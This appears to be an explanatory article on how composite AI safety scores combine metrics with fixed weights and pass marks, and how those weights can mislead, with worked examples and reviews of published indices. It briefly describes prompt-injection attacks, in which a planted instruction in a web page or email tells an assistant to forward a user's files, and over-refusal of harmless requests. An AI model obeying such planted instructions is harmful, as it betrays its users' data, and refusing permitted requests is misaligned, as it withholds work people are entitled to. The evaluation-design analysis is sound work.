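# Fixed weights and pass marks in composite AI safety scores: when they hold and how they fail

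## What is a composite safety score, and what does it assume when its weights and pass mark never change?

A composite safety score combines several measurements of an AI system into one number, usually by taking a weighted average. Buyers use the score to compare systems. Regulators and company release teams can also set a pass mark, a fixed score they use to approve, grade or refuse a system.

Composite scores were in use long before they were applied to AI. Statisticians call them composite indicators, and the United Nations has published one of the best known, the Human Development Index, since 1990. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the usual argument for them, that people take in one figure more easily than many separate ones. It also lists drawbacks, including that a composite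 can hide serious failings in some of its dimensions. In AI, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis announced a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* on 1 December 2026. The index combines five evaluations of language models into one score.

### Metrics, and how to put them on one scale

A metric is one measured input to the score, such as the share of harmful requests that a system refuses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry describes one such test, with 400 items on subjects including cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. A judge (here a classifier program) decides whether each reply counts as safe.

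A refusal rate alone is a poor safety score because a system that refused everything would rank first. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) separates two failures that a single refusal rate conflates: harmful compliance, where a model produces unsafe content, and over-refusal, where it refuses a harmless request. Evaluators therefore add a second metric for harmless requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry covers 450 prompts, including harmless ones that sound dangerous and similar ones that are unsafe, to test for both errors. Artificial Analysis combines the refusal rate on harmful tasks with the compliance rate on harmless ones, and gives refusal the larger weight.

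Metrics rarely arrive on one scale. A refusal rate is a share and an incident count is not, and with incidents fewer is better. The evaluator first turns every metric round so that a higher value means better performance, as the European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises, and then normalises, which means converting the raw values X to a common scale. Two methods are common:

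- Min-max: x = (X − X_min) / (X_max − X_min). The worst system in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1.
- Standardisation: x = (X − mean) / standard deviation. An average system gets 0, and a system one standard deviation better than average gets 1.

Suppose the systems in a group refuse between 70% and 100% of harmful requests, with a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of 5 points. A system that refuses 95% gets 0.83 by min-max and 2.0 by standardisation. Both values depend on the other systems in the group. If a new system that refuses only 45% joins, the min-max value of the 95% system rises to 0.91, although its refusal rate has not changed. The OECD handbook says that builders must recalculate old scores when new data change the minimum or maximum. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, note a similar weakness in standardisation, which does not help comparison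 between years if the mean and variance change. An evaluator whose metrics are all shares between 0 and 1 can avoid this by using the shares without rescaling them.

### The weighted average and a worked example

Once the metrics share a scale, the evaluator gives each metric xᵢ a nominal weight wᵢ, meaning the weight written in the formula. The weights add up to 1, and the score is

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

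The OECD handbook calls weights value judgements, whichever method produces them. This applies to equal weights too. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an overall grade that is an equal-weight average of dimensions scored from 0 to 100. That choice makes ten points on one dimension worth the same as ten on any other.

The pass mark then turns the number into a decision. Some schemes have several possible outcomes instead of just pass or fail. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, pairs a weighted score with states that run from "deployable" through "restricted" to "blocked". Three versions of a face recognition system scored 0.48, 0.52 and 0.71, and none reached "deployable". Alsayed intends the states to support human judgement, not to trigger decisions automatically, and a plain pass mark leaves less room for that judgement.

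An imaginary score has three metrics and a pass mark of 0.80. The third metric is the share of instructions planted in documents by an attacker that an assistant ignores. For example, a web page or email that the assistant opens may contain an order to forward the user's files.

| Metric | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Answering of harmless requests | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
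| Resistance to planted instructions | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Composite score | | 0.825 | 0.795 |
| Verdict at 0.80 | | pass | fail |

For System A the sum is 0.475 + 0.270 + 0.080 = 0.825. For System B it is 0.400 + 0.225 + 0.170 = 0.795. A system that refused every request and ignored every planted instruction would score 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.70 and fail, as the formula's designer intended. But System A passes while obeying 60 of every 100 planted instructions, and its resistance could drop from 0.40 to 0.275 before its total fell to the pass mark. System B fails by 0.005 and would pass if it refused one more harmful request in every hundred.

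### Weights as exchange rates

It is natural to read a weight of 0.5 as "this metric is half of what matters". Designers often choose weights in that spirit, for example by giving experts 100 tokens to spread over the metrics according to importance. In a weighted average, though, a weight does a different job. If metric i changes by Δxᵢ, the total stays the same only if metric j changes by

Δxⱼ = −(wᵢ / wⱼ) × Δxᵢ

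The ratio of two weights is therefore an exchange rate, the number of points one metric must gain to offset a one-point loss in the other. In the example, the rate between refusal and resistance to planted instructions is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, so a system that starts answering two more harmful requests in every hundred can restore its total by ignoring five more planted instructions in every hundred. The rate between refusal and answering harmless requests is 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67.

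This explains why A beats B. System A leads by 0.15 on each of the first two metrics, which adds 0.075 + 0.045 = 0.12 to its score. System B leads by 0.45 on the third, which adds 0.09. Anyone who accepts the ranking accepts this trade-off, whether or not anyone discussed it.

The rate is also the same whether a system ignores nearly all planted instructions or obeys nearly all of them, and it does not depend on how the system does on the remaining metric. The OECD handbook calls this second property preference independence and describes it as a very strong condition. Its example comes from ecology, where laboratory experiments found that several acidifying pollutants together harm plant growth substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. Something similar could well hold for AI systems, because reliable refusal of a user's harmful requests is worth less if an attacker can get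 the same behaviour by hiding the request in a file. A weighted average is therefore an approximation even for a single deployment at one time, and reusing it elsewhere adds further assumptions.

### Five assumptions behind reusing the formula

Suppose an organisation fixes the formula's weights at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and its pass mark at 0.80, then applies it for years to a story-writing service, a medical helpline and an agent that handles email. The organisation is making five assumptions.

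1. The trade-off between metrics is the same in every domain. The email agent reads text from strangers all day and the story writer hardly ever does, yet the rate of 2.5 applies to both. Some designers state a narrower scope. The default weights in *CORTEX* (2025), a composite risk score for AI systems, are meant for general-purpose systems that face the public but are not safety-critical. The OECD handbook likewise cautions that expert weights may reflect local conditions and may not transfer from one area to another.

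2. The spread and correlation of the metrics are the same. A metric on which every system scores 0.99 cannot separate them, however large its weight, and two metrics that rise and fall together can dominate a third. Hence a metric's effective weight, its share of the variation in the total, may be far from its nominal weight, and it can change while the formula stands still.

3. Each metric still measures what it did. Test questions can leak into training data, and evaluators replace their judges. Even a familiar name is no guarantee. The HarmBench results that Stanford AIMS Lab lists come from putting each request to the model directly, whereas the original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and uses another judge. A formula with the entry "HarmBench, 0.5" leaves open which of the two an evaluator ran.

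4. The stakes and base rates behind the pass mark are the same. A base rate is how often a hazard turns up in real use. At a refusal score of 0.95, a service that receives ten harmful requests a month answers one every two months, and a service that receives 10,000 a day answers 500 a day (if real requests resemble the test). The damage from each answer varies as well. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which proposes a weighted score for judges themselves, allows that different applications may need different weights because the costs of failure depend on the deployment.

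5. Nobody optimises against the formula. A developer who knows the weights can work out where a point is cheapest to gain, and that need not be where users are most exposed. Paruolo and colleagues mention the policymaker who might merge universities just because a popular league table favours large ones. The merged university would climb the table without any student being better taught.

A designer can make one set of weights easier to defend by measuring fewer kinds of harm. Artificial Analysis restricted its Safety Index to harms that nearly everyone condemns. It left out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where context plays a large role. As a result, a hospital whose main concern is privacy can't use the score to assess it.

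### Change across domains and change over time

The five assumptions can fail across domains, when the same system is used at the same time in two deployments with different users, tools and hazards. They can also fail over time, as models, attacks and tests change around a single deployment. Trade-offs and stakes vary mostly between deployments, although the stakes of an existing deployment also change if its owner connects it to a payment system. Outdated tests and developers who have learned the formula are mostly problems that develop over time. Spread and correlation can shift in either case.

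These two problems call for different remedies. An organisation with varied deployments can keep several sets of weights, but it can then no longer compare all its systems on one scale. If the formula has become outdated, the organisation has to replace it, and a score of 0.82 from last year is then not comparable with a 0.82 from this year. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the formula in November for its Decision Index, which scores models on making decisions and judging their own confidence. It cut the weight of two tests from 25% to 15% each and dropped a third, WildGuardTest, because it was saturated, meaning that nearly all models now score near the top.

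The OECD handbook accepts fixed weights for tracking how a set of variables evolves, but says weights must change over time if the aim is to define best practice or set priorities. A safety score with a pass mark tends to serve both purposes. Its owner wants scores they can compare from year to year and a verdict that fits current conditions, and fixed weights suit the comparison much better than the verdict.

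### What would count as a failure

Broken assumptions do not always change the ranking. If System A scored higher than System B on all three metrics, A would rank higher under any set of positive weights.

A composite safety score can rank systems wrongly, placing A above B in a deployment where someone who knew the consequences would prefer B. Designers can check for this risk by varying the weights. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other physical agents, recommends recomputing the ranking under at least three sets of weights and flagging every reversal. A reversal is a sign that the original ranking may be wrong, but it is wrong only if the consequences in that deployment favor the other order.

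A score can rank systems correctly and still wrongly pass or refuse one, for example when the pass mark is too low for the setting. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026), a study of ratings for positioning, navigation and timing systems, counts these errors separately from changes in rank. It reports the fraction of designs whose level changes between threat scenarios, and how often levels change when only the weights vary. For AI, the worrying case is that System A is allowed to run an email agent because it scored 0.825. The usual safeguard is a gate, which is a minimum score on a single metric. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves why a weighted average is not enough: it can always rank a system higher even though that system is worse on the critical metric.

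The third failure is that the meaning of a score changes while the number stays the same. This is harder to notice because it can happen before anyone makes a bad decision. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* makes this possibility unusually clear. A good grade there means that a system's risk is as low as, or lower than, that of a reference group of accessible models "available today", not that the system is free of risk. If the reference group later improves, a system that keeps its old certificate has a grade based on a comparison with models few people still use.

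## How do published AI safety scores set their weights, and what is the case for keeping them fixed?

Designers mostly set the weights in published AI safety scores by judgement. Some pick numbers, some average everything equally, and one leaves part of the weighting to a panel of experts. None of the four scores below bases its weights on data about which systems later caused harm.

### Weighing refusal against helpfulness

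The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis covered 56 models at its launch in December 2026. Four of its five evaluations adapt public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth itself, to see whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Models face harmful requests and harmless ones about the same type of harm, and the score is a "refusal-weighted mean" of two rates. In its simplest, arithmetic form such a mean is

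S = wR + (1 − w)C, with w > 0.5

where R is the share of harmful requests refused and C the share of harmless requests answered.

The ranking of models can depend on the exact value of w, even when w is above one half. Suppose model X refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model Y scores 90% on both. Y ranks higher if w is 0.6 (0.900 against 0.868), and X ranks higher if w is 0.75 (0.910 against 0.900). The order changes at about 0.71.

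Artificial Analysis favoured refusal because its index covers the harms that its industry partners named as most concerning. It also charts the refusal rate separately, so readers who want a different balance do not have to rely on the composite. Scale Labs, which publishes the original FORTRESS test, sets no weight. It pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one and reports risk and over-refusal as separate scores.

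The argument for weighting refusal heavily depends on leaving out areas where the right answer varies with context. Artificial Analysis plans to add such areas later, including data privacy. The argument is weaker there because refusing doesn't always make people safer, as when an assistant refuses to show a patient's records to the patient's own doctor.

### Equal weights

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in November 2024. *HELM Safety* tested 24 models on five benchmarks and ranked them by the plain mean of their five scores. The researchers picked each benchmark to cover a different kind of risk: BBQ for social discrimination, SimpleSafetyTests for blunt, obviously harmful requests, HarmBench for jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards), XSTest for excessive refusal, and Anthropic Red Team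 for attacks that people wrote with and without a model's help.

Weighting the five benchmarks equally still favours safe responses, because three of them, with 60% of the total weight, reward nothing else. The benchmarks also differ widely in size. Stanford AIMS lists 100 items for *SimpleSafetyTests* and 995 for *Anthropic Red Team*, so one answer on *SimpleSafetyTests* moves the total by 0.002, about ten times as much as one answer on *Anthropic Red Team*. Stanford AIMS now marks both as saturated, along with HarmBench and XSTest. The leaderboard has grown to 81 models and still uses its 2024 formula, but four of the five benchmarks no longer separate the best models well.

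The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines equal weights with expert discretion. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, grades companies and not individual models. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. Seven reviewers read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know, on the US grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A− is 3.7 and F is 0. Then

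domain score = mean of the reviewers' grades in that domain

overall score = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₆) / 6

The institute fixed each domain's weight at one sixth but set no weights for the indicators inside it, so that reviewers could stress whatever they judged most critical. The number of indicators in a domain still has some influence on how much each one counts. If a reviewer counts indicators equally within a domain, each of the four in Existential Safety makes up 1/24 of the overall score (4.2%), and each of the ten in Information Sharing makes up 1/60 (1.7%).

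The institute kept all 35 indicators from its Winter 2025 edition and added two under Current Harms, one on major safety incidents and how companies responded, and one on military use of AI. Current Harms therefore went from seven indicators to nine, so for the same reviewer each of the older seven fell from 2.4% to 1.9% of the total. The institute also added Mistral to the list of companies and a new member to the panel.

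### Default weights with the context in the inputs

*CORTEX* publishes a full set of numbers. It is a risk score, so higher is worse, and it rates 29 groups of vulnerabilities for a given type of deployment:

Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

U measures severity by combining likelihood L and impact I, each from 0 to 5, as U = 1 − e^(−3LI/25). The other five inputs describe the deployment. The table shows how the score works for prompt injection (planted instructions), using the default values for two types of system.

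| Input | Weight | Chat assistant | Diagnostic assistant in healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| U: severity of the vulnerability | 0.35 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| C: sensitivity of the setting | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| G: level of oversight the system calls for | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| T: technical exposure | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| E: reach of the deployment | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| R: risk left after safeguards | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
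| Score | | 0.756 | 0.881 |
| Risk tier | | High | Critical |

The designers chose the weights by judgement. They wanted severity to dominate, and they gave governance and residual risk 0.15 each to reflect regulatory scrutiny and the chance that controls fail. Organisations may replace the default weights, but the designers left preset weights for healthcare and infrastructure to future work.

This design answers part of the objection to fixed weights, because the same formula gives a hospital a higher score than a chat service. But moving from the chat assistant to the diagnostic assistant adds 0.125 to every vulnerability's score, so the order of the 29 stays the same unless someone also revises L or I. The tiers are fixed too, and the Critical tier starts at 0.85. For the chat assistant, a vulnerability with the highest possible likelihood and impact scores 0.770, so none of its vulnerabilities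 can be rated Critical.

*CORTEX* estimates uncertainty with simulations that vary the inputs but keep the weights at their defaults. In these simulations, the score for prompt injection has a standard deviation of 0.012. Making the six weights equal would lower the score from 0.756 to 0.710, a change almost four times that standard deviation. The reported spread therefore omits uncertainty about the weights, which may well be the larger source.

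### Comparable scores

The most important reason to keep weights fixed is that people want to compare scores. If the weights stay the same, any change in the total comes from changes in the metrics. If they move from w to w′ while the metrics move from x to x′, the change has two parts:

S′ − S = Σ w′ᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) + Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ

The second part does not reflect any change in the system. System A, from the earlier example, scored 0.825 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Taking 0.1 of weight from refusal and adding it to resistance to planted instructions lowers the score to 0.770, below the pass mark of 0.80, even though the system has not changed. A regulator tracking a trend, or a buyer comparing this year's offer with last year's, has good reason to want the second part to be zero.

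Fixed weights make scores comparable only in the sense that the same formula produced them, and people usually want to compare safety. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests someone built. Whether a better score means more safety depends on the tests.

Even a single table can mix results from different kinds of system. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is sensible because a motivated attacker would meet the models in those conditions. But a company's system will do better than the published score suggests if it runs an open-weight model behind a good filter.

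The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), and 2.28, a C, in Summer 2026. The fall of 0.03 could come from OpenAI's conduct, the two new indicators or the change in the panel, and readers can't tell from the totals which of these caused it. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is much harder to attribute to changes in the method.

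A larger problem is that models with equal total scores can behave quite differently. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models for the UK's AI Security Institute. They used item response theory, statistical methods that infer an underlying trait from answers to individual test items. Three factors explained most of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Because many benchmarks overlap, a composite built mainly from refusal tests could rise year after year, even with a fixed formula, while models got stricter and no more truthful.

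*CORTEX* publishes its weights, so a critic who wants to double the weight on governance can put the new number into the formula and see which scores change. Critics can't check the Future of Life Institute's discretionary weights this way, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and its scorecard gives domain results as letters. Converting Meta's six letters to grade points and averaging them gives 1.05, but the published score is 1.32, because each letter covers a range. The institute acknowledges a tension between leaving the weighting to experts and keeping it consistent. Public weights also have a drawback, which is that developers can easily read them too.

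### Weights that nobody can pick afterwards

Fixing the weights in advance also helps keep the scoring honest, because anyone who sets them after seeing the results can usually find a set that favours the system they prefer. In the earlier example, System A beats System B when resistance to planted instructions has a weight of 0.20, but B wins if that weight is more than 0.25, however the rest is split between the other two metrics. B's vendor could easily defend 0.30 on principle.

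Choosing which tests to report in effect sets their weights, because a test left out has a weight of zero. Kaiyom and colleagues checked which of their five benchmarks had published results for the 24 models. No model had full, current results on more than three, and 16 had none. Anthropic's three Claude 3 models and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo each had results on three, but the only benchmark they had in common was XSTest. The researchers also cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. By March 2024, developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models. A developer who reports an average of five benchmarks could choose them from those 12 in 792 ways. Fixing the list of benchmarks and the formula beforehand takes that choice away from the developer.

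Fixed weights offer the most protection when they are set before the systems they score exist. A designer who sets weights after the results of current models are public can see whom the weights favour. Discretionary weights offer even less protection, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers know which company they are grading when they decide what matters most. Averaging across several reviewers limits the influence of each one, but it does not help if they share a preference.

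### Rough weights and fitted weights

Fixed weights such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would often predict harm better than weights fitted to data. A statistician could record how much harm past systems caused and use regression to find the weights that best predict it. But regression fits chance patterns in its sample along with the real one, and the chance patterns do not recur in new systems.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for fixed weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He called a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are statistically optimal for the data, and "improper" if they are chosen by intuition, set at random or all equal. He compared how well each kind predicted real outcomes using correlations, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance. For regression, he measured the correlation on new cases rather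 than those used to fit the weights.

| Outcome | Expert judges (average) | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades of psychology graduate students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights beat regression in the first two rows and lost in the third. Sample size probably explains much of this. The grades came from 90 students with ten predictors each, or nine students per predictor, while the diagnoses came from 861 patients with 11 test scores each, or 78 per predictor. Even random weights with the right signs averaged 0.51 for the students' grades.

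AI safety scores are much closer to the student example than to the patient example. The Future of Life Institute scores nine companies on 37 indicators, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit any outcome perfectly. If rough weights are nearly as accurate, an organisation can fix its weights to keep scores comparable and guard against cherry-picked weights, with little loss of accuracy. This is the best support Dawes offers for fixed weights, though he does not show that any particular set is right.

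Dawes's result also has conditions, and safety scores meet only some of them. The designer must choose relevant predictors and know whether each one rises or falls with the outcome. A measure of how often a model refuses harmful requests usually meets these conditions. Dawes also standardised the predictors before weighting them equally, whereas many safety scores average raw percentages. He could check his predictions against an outcome, but safety scores rarely have one. Without one, no one can say whether a score's rough weights predict harm about as well as the best weights would.

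The condition that safety scores are most likely to break concerns correlation. Rough weights do little damage when the predictors tend to rise and fall together, because then almost any weighting puts the systems in a similar order. Take two standardised metrics with correlation r, and compare equal weights with weights of a and 1 − a. The correlation between the two totals is

ρ = √[ ((1 + r) / 2) / (a² + (1 − a)² + 2a(1 − a)r) ]

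With a = 0.7 and r = 0.5, ρ is 0.97, and the choice of weights hardly matters. With the same a, ρ falls to 0.82 at r = −0.5 and to 0.64 at r = −0.8. When models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, the two metrics are negatively correlated and much of the ranking depends on the weights. Equal weights are probably fine for combining several tests that all measure strict refusal.

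Dawes also described a choice where there was no outcome data for fitting the weights. The Denver police wanted a new bullet, and the researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had ballistics experts rate the candidates on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The people involved could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet with more stopping power and a lower risk of injury than the standard one, which meant the exact weights made little difference to that comparison. The same is true of a safety score when a new system beats the old one on every metric, but not when the new system refuses more harmful requests and also more harmless ones.

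## Does a metric with half the weight decide half the score?

A metric with half the weight usually doesn't decide half the score. Its influence on the ranking also depends on how widely the systems differ on it and how it correlates with the other metrics, neither of which appears in the formula.

### Two ways to measure influence

Both measures start from the variance of the total, which describes how much the scores differ across a group of systems. For a weighted average it is

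Var(S) = w′Σw = w₁²σ₁² + … + wₖ²σₖ² + 2(w₁w₂σ₁₂ + w₁w₃σ₁₃ + …)

Here w is the list of weights, σᵢ is the standard deviation of metric i, and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of metrics i and j. In this formula Σ is the covariance matrix (the table of all the variances and covariances), not a sum.

The effective weight of metric i is its share of that variance:

eᵢ = Cov(wᵢxᵢ, S) / Var(S)

Effective weights add up to 1, but one of them can be negative. This happens when systems that do well on a metric tend to do so badly on the others that their totals are below average. Paruolo and colleagues object that a negative number cannot be a portion of a variance. They prefer the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

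ηᵢ² = Var(E[S | xᵢ]) / Var(S)

E[S | xᵢ] is the average total among systems with a given value of metric i. The ratio is the fraction of the variance in the total that would disappear, on average, if all systems had the same value of that metric. It lies between 0 and 1 and works even when the relation between metric and total is curved. When the relation is linear, the ratio equals the squared correlation.

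When the metrics are uncorrelated and the relation is linear, both measures reduce to wᵢ²σᵢ² / Var(S). The weight is squared, so large weights gain influence at the expense of small ones. Even if all three metrics have the same spread, nominal weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 produce shares of about 66%, 24% and 11%.

Effective weight and the correlation ratio differ more when metrics are correlated. A metric's correlation ratio includes variation in the score that comes from other metrics correlated with it. A metric outside the formula has an effective weight of zero, but its correlation ratio can be high if it closely tracks a metric in the formula.

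### A dean who wants three things to count equally

Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who grades staff on publications, teaching and administrative work. She wants the three to matter equally, so she gives each a weight of 1/3.

Suppose first that the metrics are uncorrelated, and that publications have a variance of 7 while the other two have a variance of 1 each. The variance of the grade is (7 + 1 + 1) / 9 = 1, of which publications account for 7/9 and the other two for 1/9 each. (The paper has 1/63 for the smaller shares, but its own formula gives 1/9, and the three shares must add to 1.) A lecturer one standard deviation above average in publishing gains 0.88 on the grade, while one who is one standard deviation above average in teaching gains 0.33.

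The dean can fix this by standardising the metrics so that each has a variance of 1. But suppose teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are unrelated to either.

| Metric | Nominal weight | Share with variances 7, 1, 1 | Effective weight with correlation 0.7 | Correlation ratio with correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 33% | 78% | 23% | 0.23 |
| Teaching | 33% | 11% | 39% | 0.66 |
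| Administration | 33% | 11% | 39% | 0.66 |

The correlation ratios add up to more than 1 because the variation that teaching and administration share is counted for both. Teaching counts almost three times as much as publications by correlation ratio and 1.7 times as much by effective weight, so the researchers on her staff have a fair complaint by either measure.

*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives an exact remedy for standardised metrics. It multiplies the intended weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix, which makes each metric's correlation with the total proportional to its intended weight. For the dean, this gives weights of about 46% for publications and 27% each for teaching and administration. These weights are right only while the correlation is 0.7. If it fell to zero the next year, the same weights would give publications 59% of the variance.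 The dean can't keep both the weights and each metric's influence fixed unless the correlation stays the same from year to year.

### Six published indices

Paruolo and colleagues compared declared and actual influence in six well-known indices. They took the metric with the largest weight as a reference, calculated every other metric's weight and correlation ratio relative to it, and recorded the largest mismatch:

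d = maxᵢ | wᵢ/w₁ − ηᵢ²/η₁² |

A value of 0 means that the influence of every metric matches its declared weight.

| Index | d | An example of the match or mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2010 | 0.07 | Three parts with equal weights have ratios of 0.84 to 0.90 |
| Index of African Governance | 0.34 | Five parts have equal weights, but rule of law has a ratio of 0.76 and the rest 0.50 to 0.63 |
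| Academic Ranking of World Universities | 0.36 | Weights are 10% or 20%, but every metric has 14% to 19% of the influence |
| Times Higher Education Supplement university ranking | 0.42 | The teacher–student ratio has 20% of the weight and 9% of the influence |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | 0.63 | School enrolment has a weight of 11% and life expectancy 33%, but their ratios are 0.81 and 0.80 |
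| Sustainable Society Index | 0.91 | Two parts each have a weight of 2/7, but their ratios are 0.64 and 0.06 |

Teaching had less influence on the Times Higher ranking than its weight implied, and the difference went largely to employers' opinions. In *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo rescaled the ratios to add up to 100% and found that employers' opinions had 10% of the weight but 24% of the influence.

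A large d does little harm when the metrics rise and fall together, as with Dawes's rough weights. The four metrics in the 2009 Human Development Index had an average correlation of 0.74, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". The problem is more serious in the Sustainable Society Index, where some parts had correlations as low as −0.62, and a part that the index's designers thought deserved more than a quarter of the weight had almost no influence on the result.

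### Targets that no positive weights can reach

A designer who finds such a mismatch may try to adjust the weights until the influence comes out as intended. Paruolo and colleagues worked out when this is possible, assuming linear relations. If zᵢ² is the influence that metric i should have relative to metric 1, the required weights are

w* = Σ⁻¹g / (1′Σ⁻¹g), with gᵢ = zᵢσᵢ/σ₁

where 1 is a column of ones. Only one set of weights that adds up to 1 meets the target. If that set contains a negative number, no set of positive weights will do.

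A designer might combine two standardised refusal tests that have a correlation of 0.8 and want the second to have half the influence of the first. If the second test has zero weight, the total is just the first test's score, but the second test still has a correlation ratio of 0.8² = 0.64, compared with 1 for the first. To bring the second test's ratio down to half the first's, the designer would need weights of 1.27 and −0.27. A system would then lose points for doing better on the second test, which would be unacceptable in a safety score.

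Paruolo and colleagues ran this calculation on five of the six indices, leaving out the 2010 Human Development Index because it was already balanced. Four of the five needed negative weights to match their declared importance. Only the Sustainable Society Index could match it with positive weights, by raising the weight of one of its two main parts from 0.29 to 0.41 and cutting the other's to 0.16.

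The result depends partly on the choice of measure. By one measure, a designer in the two-test example can get effective weights of two thirds and one third by setting nominal weights of 0.65 and 0.35. By the correlation ratio, that target is unreachable, because the ratio also counts the influence a metric has through its correlation with other metrics. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, therefore split each ratio into two parts. They predict a metric from all the others and measure how much the unpredicted remainder contributes to the total. The rest of the ratio comes from correlation. If nearly all of a metric's influence comes from correlation, changing its weight may do almost nothing. If the correlation part is negative, they see a conceptual problem with the metric, since combining measures that offset each other is usually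 inadvisable.

### When refusal saturates

The spread of scores on AI safety metrics changes quickly, because developers train models on whatever the tests measure. Suppose the three metrics in the earlier formula are uncorrelated, and the systems at first differ a great deal in refusal. Later, nearly all of them refuse almost everything, while new attacks widen the differences in their scores on planted instructions.

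| Metric | Nominal weight | Standard deviation at first | Effective weight at first | Standard deviation later | Effective weight later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.5 | 0.20 | 88% | 0.02 | 2% |
| Answering of harmless requests | 0.3 | 0.10 | 8% | 0.10 | 20% |
| Resistance to planted instructions | 0.2 | 0.10 | 4% | 0.30 | 78% |

At first the variance of the total is 0.0100 + 0.0009 + 0.0004 = 0.0113, and most of it comes from refusal. Later it is 0.0001 + 0.0009 + 0.0036 = 0.0046, and most of it comes from resistance to planted instructions. With the same formula, the score has therefore changed from mostly a ranking by refusal to mostly a ranking by resistance to planted instructions.

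Standardising the metrics afresh each year would keep the effective weights at 66%, 24% and 11%, but it would change the exchange rates between metrics. Each point on a metric's original scale would add wᵢ/σᵢ to the score. At first, one point of refusal would be worth (0.5/0.20) / (0.2/0.10) = 1.25 points of resistance to planted instructions. Later it would be worth (0.5/0.02) / (0.2/0.30) = 37.5 points. A system could then make up for obeying 37 more planted instructions in a hundred by refusing one more harmful request in a hundred. For a safety score, this seems worse than letting the effective weights change.

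Safety benchmarks vary widely in how many models score near the maximum. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) collected results from six of them. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, compared with 19 of 77 on HarmBench and none of 82 on AIR-Bench 2024. In a weighted average of these three tests, Anthropic Red Team would probably do little to separate the models, whatever its nominal weight.

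Small differences on a metric with low influence can still matter. Spagliardi and colleagues compare scores of 0.957 and 0.999 on Anthropic Red Team, which mean 43 unsafe answers per thousand and one per thousand. With a weight of 0.5, the gap adds only 0.021 to the total, and the weaker model could make that up by resisting about ten more planted instructions in a hundred. Item response theory weighs questions by how well they separate models, and on its scale the same two models can be nearly five standard units apart. An evaluator could use such a scale to recover some of the lost spread before replacing the test.

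### Near-duplicate tests

Correlation can distort a score without any test reaching its ceiling. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ranks models by the average of six tests. These are tests of capability and not of safety, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same. To estimate how many separate things the six scores measure, they calculated the effective dimensionality,

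ED = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where Σ again means a sum, and λᵢ is the variance along the i-th of the independent directions in which the scores vary. If all the variation lay along one direction, ED would be 1. If six directions shared it equally, ED would be 6. Across 4,576 models it was 1.7, so the six scores behaved like roughly two.

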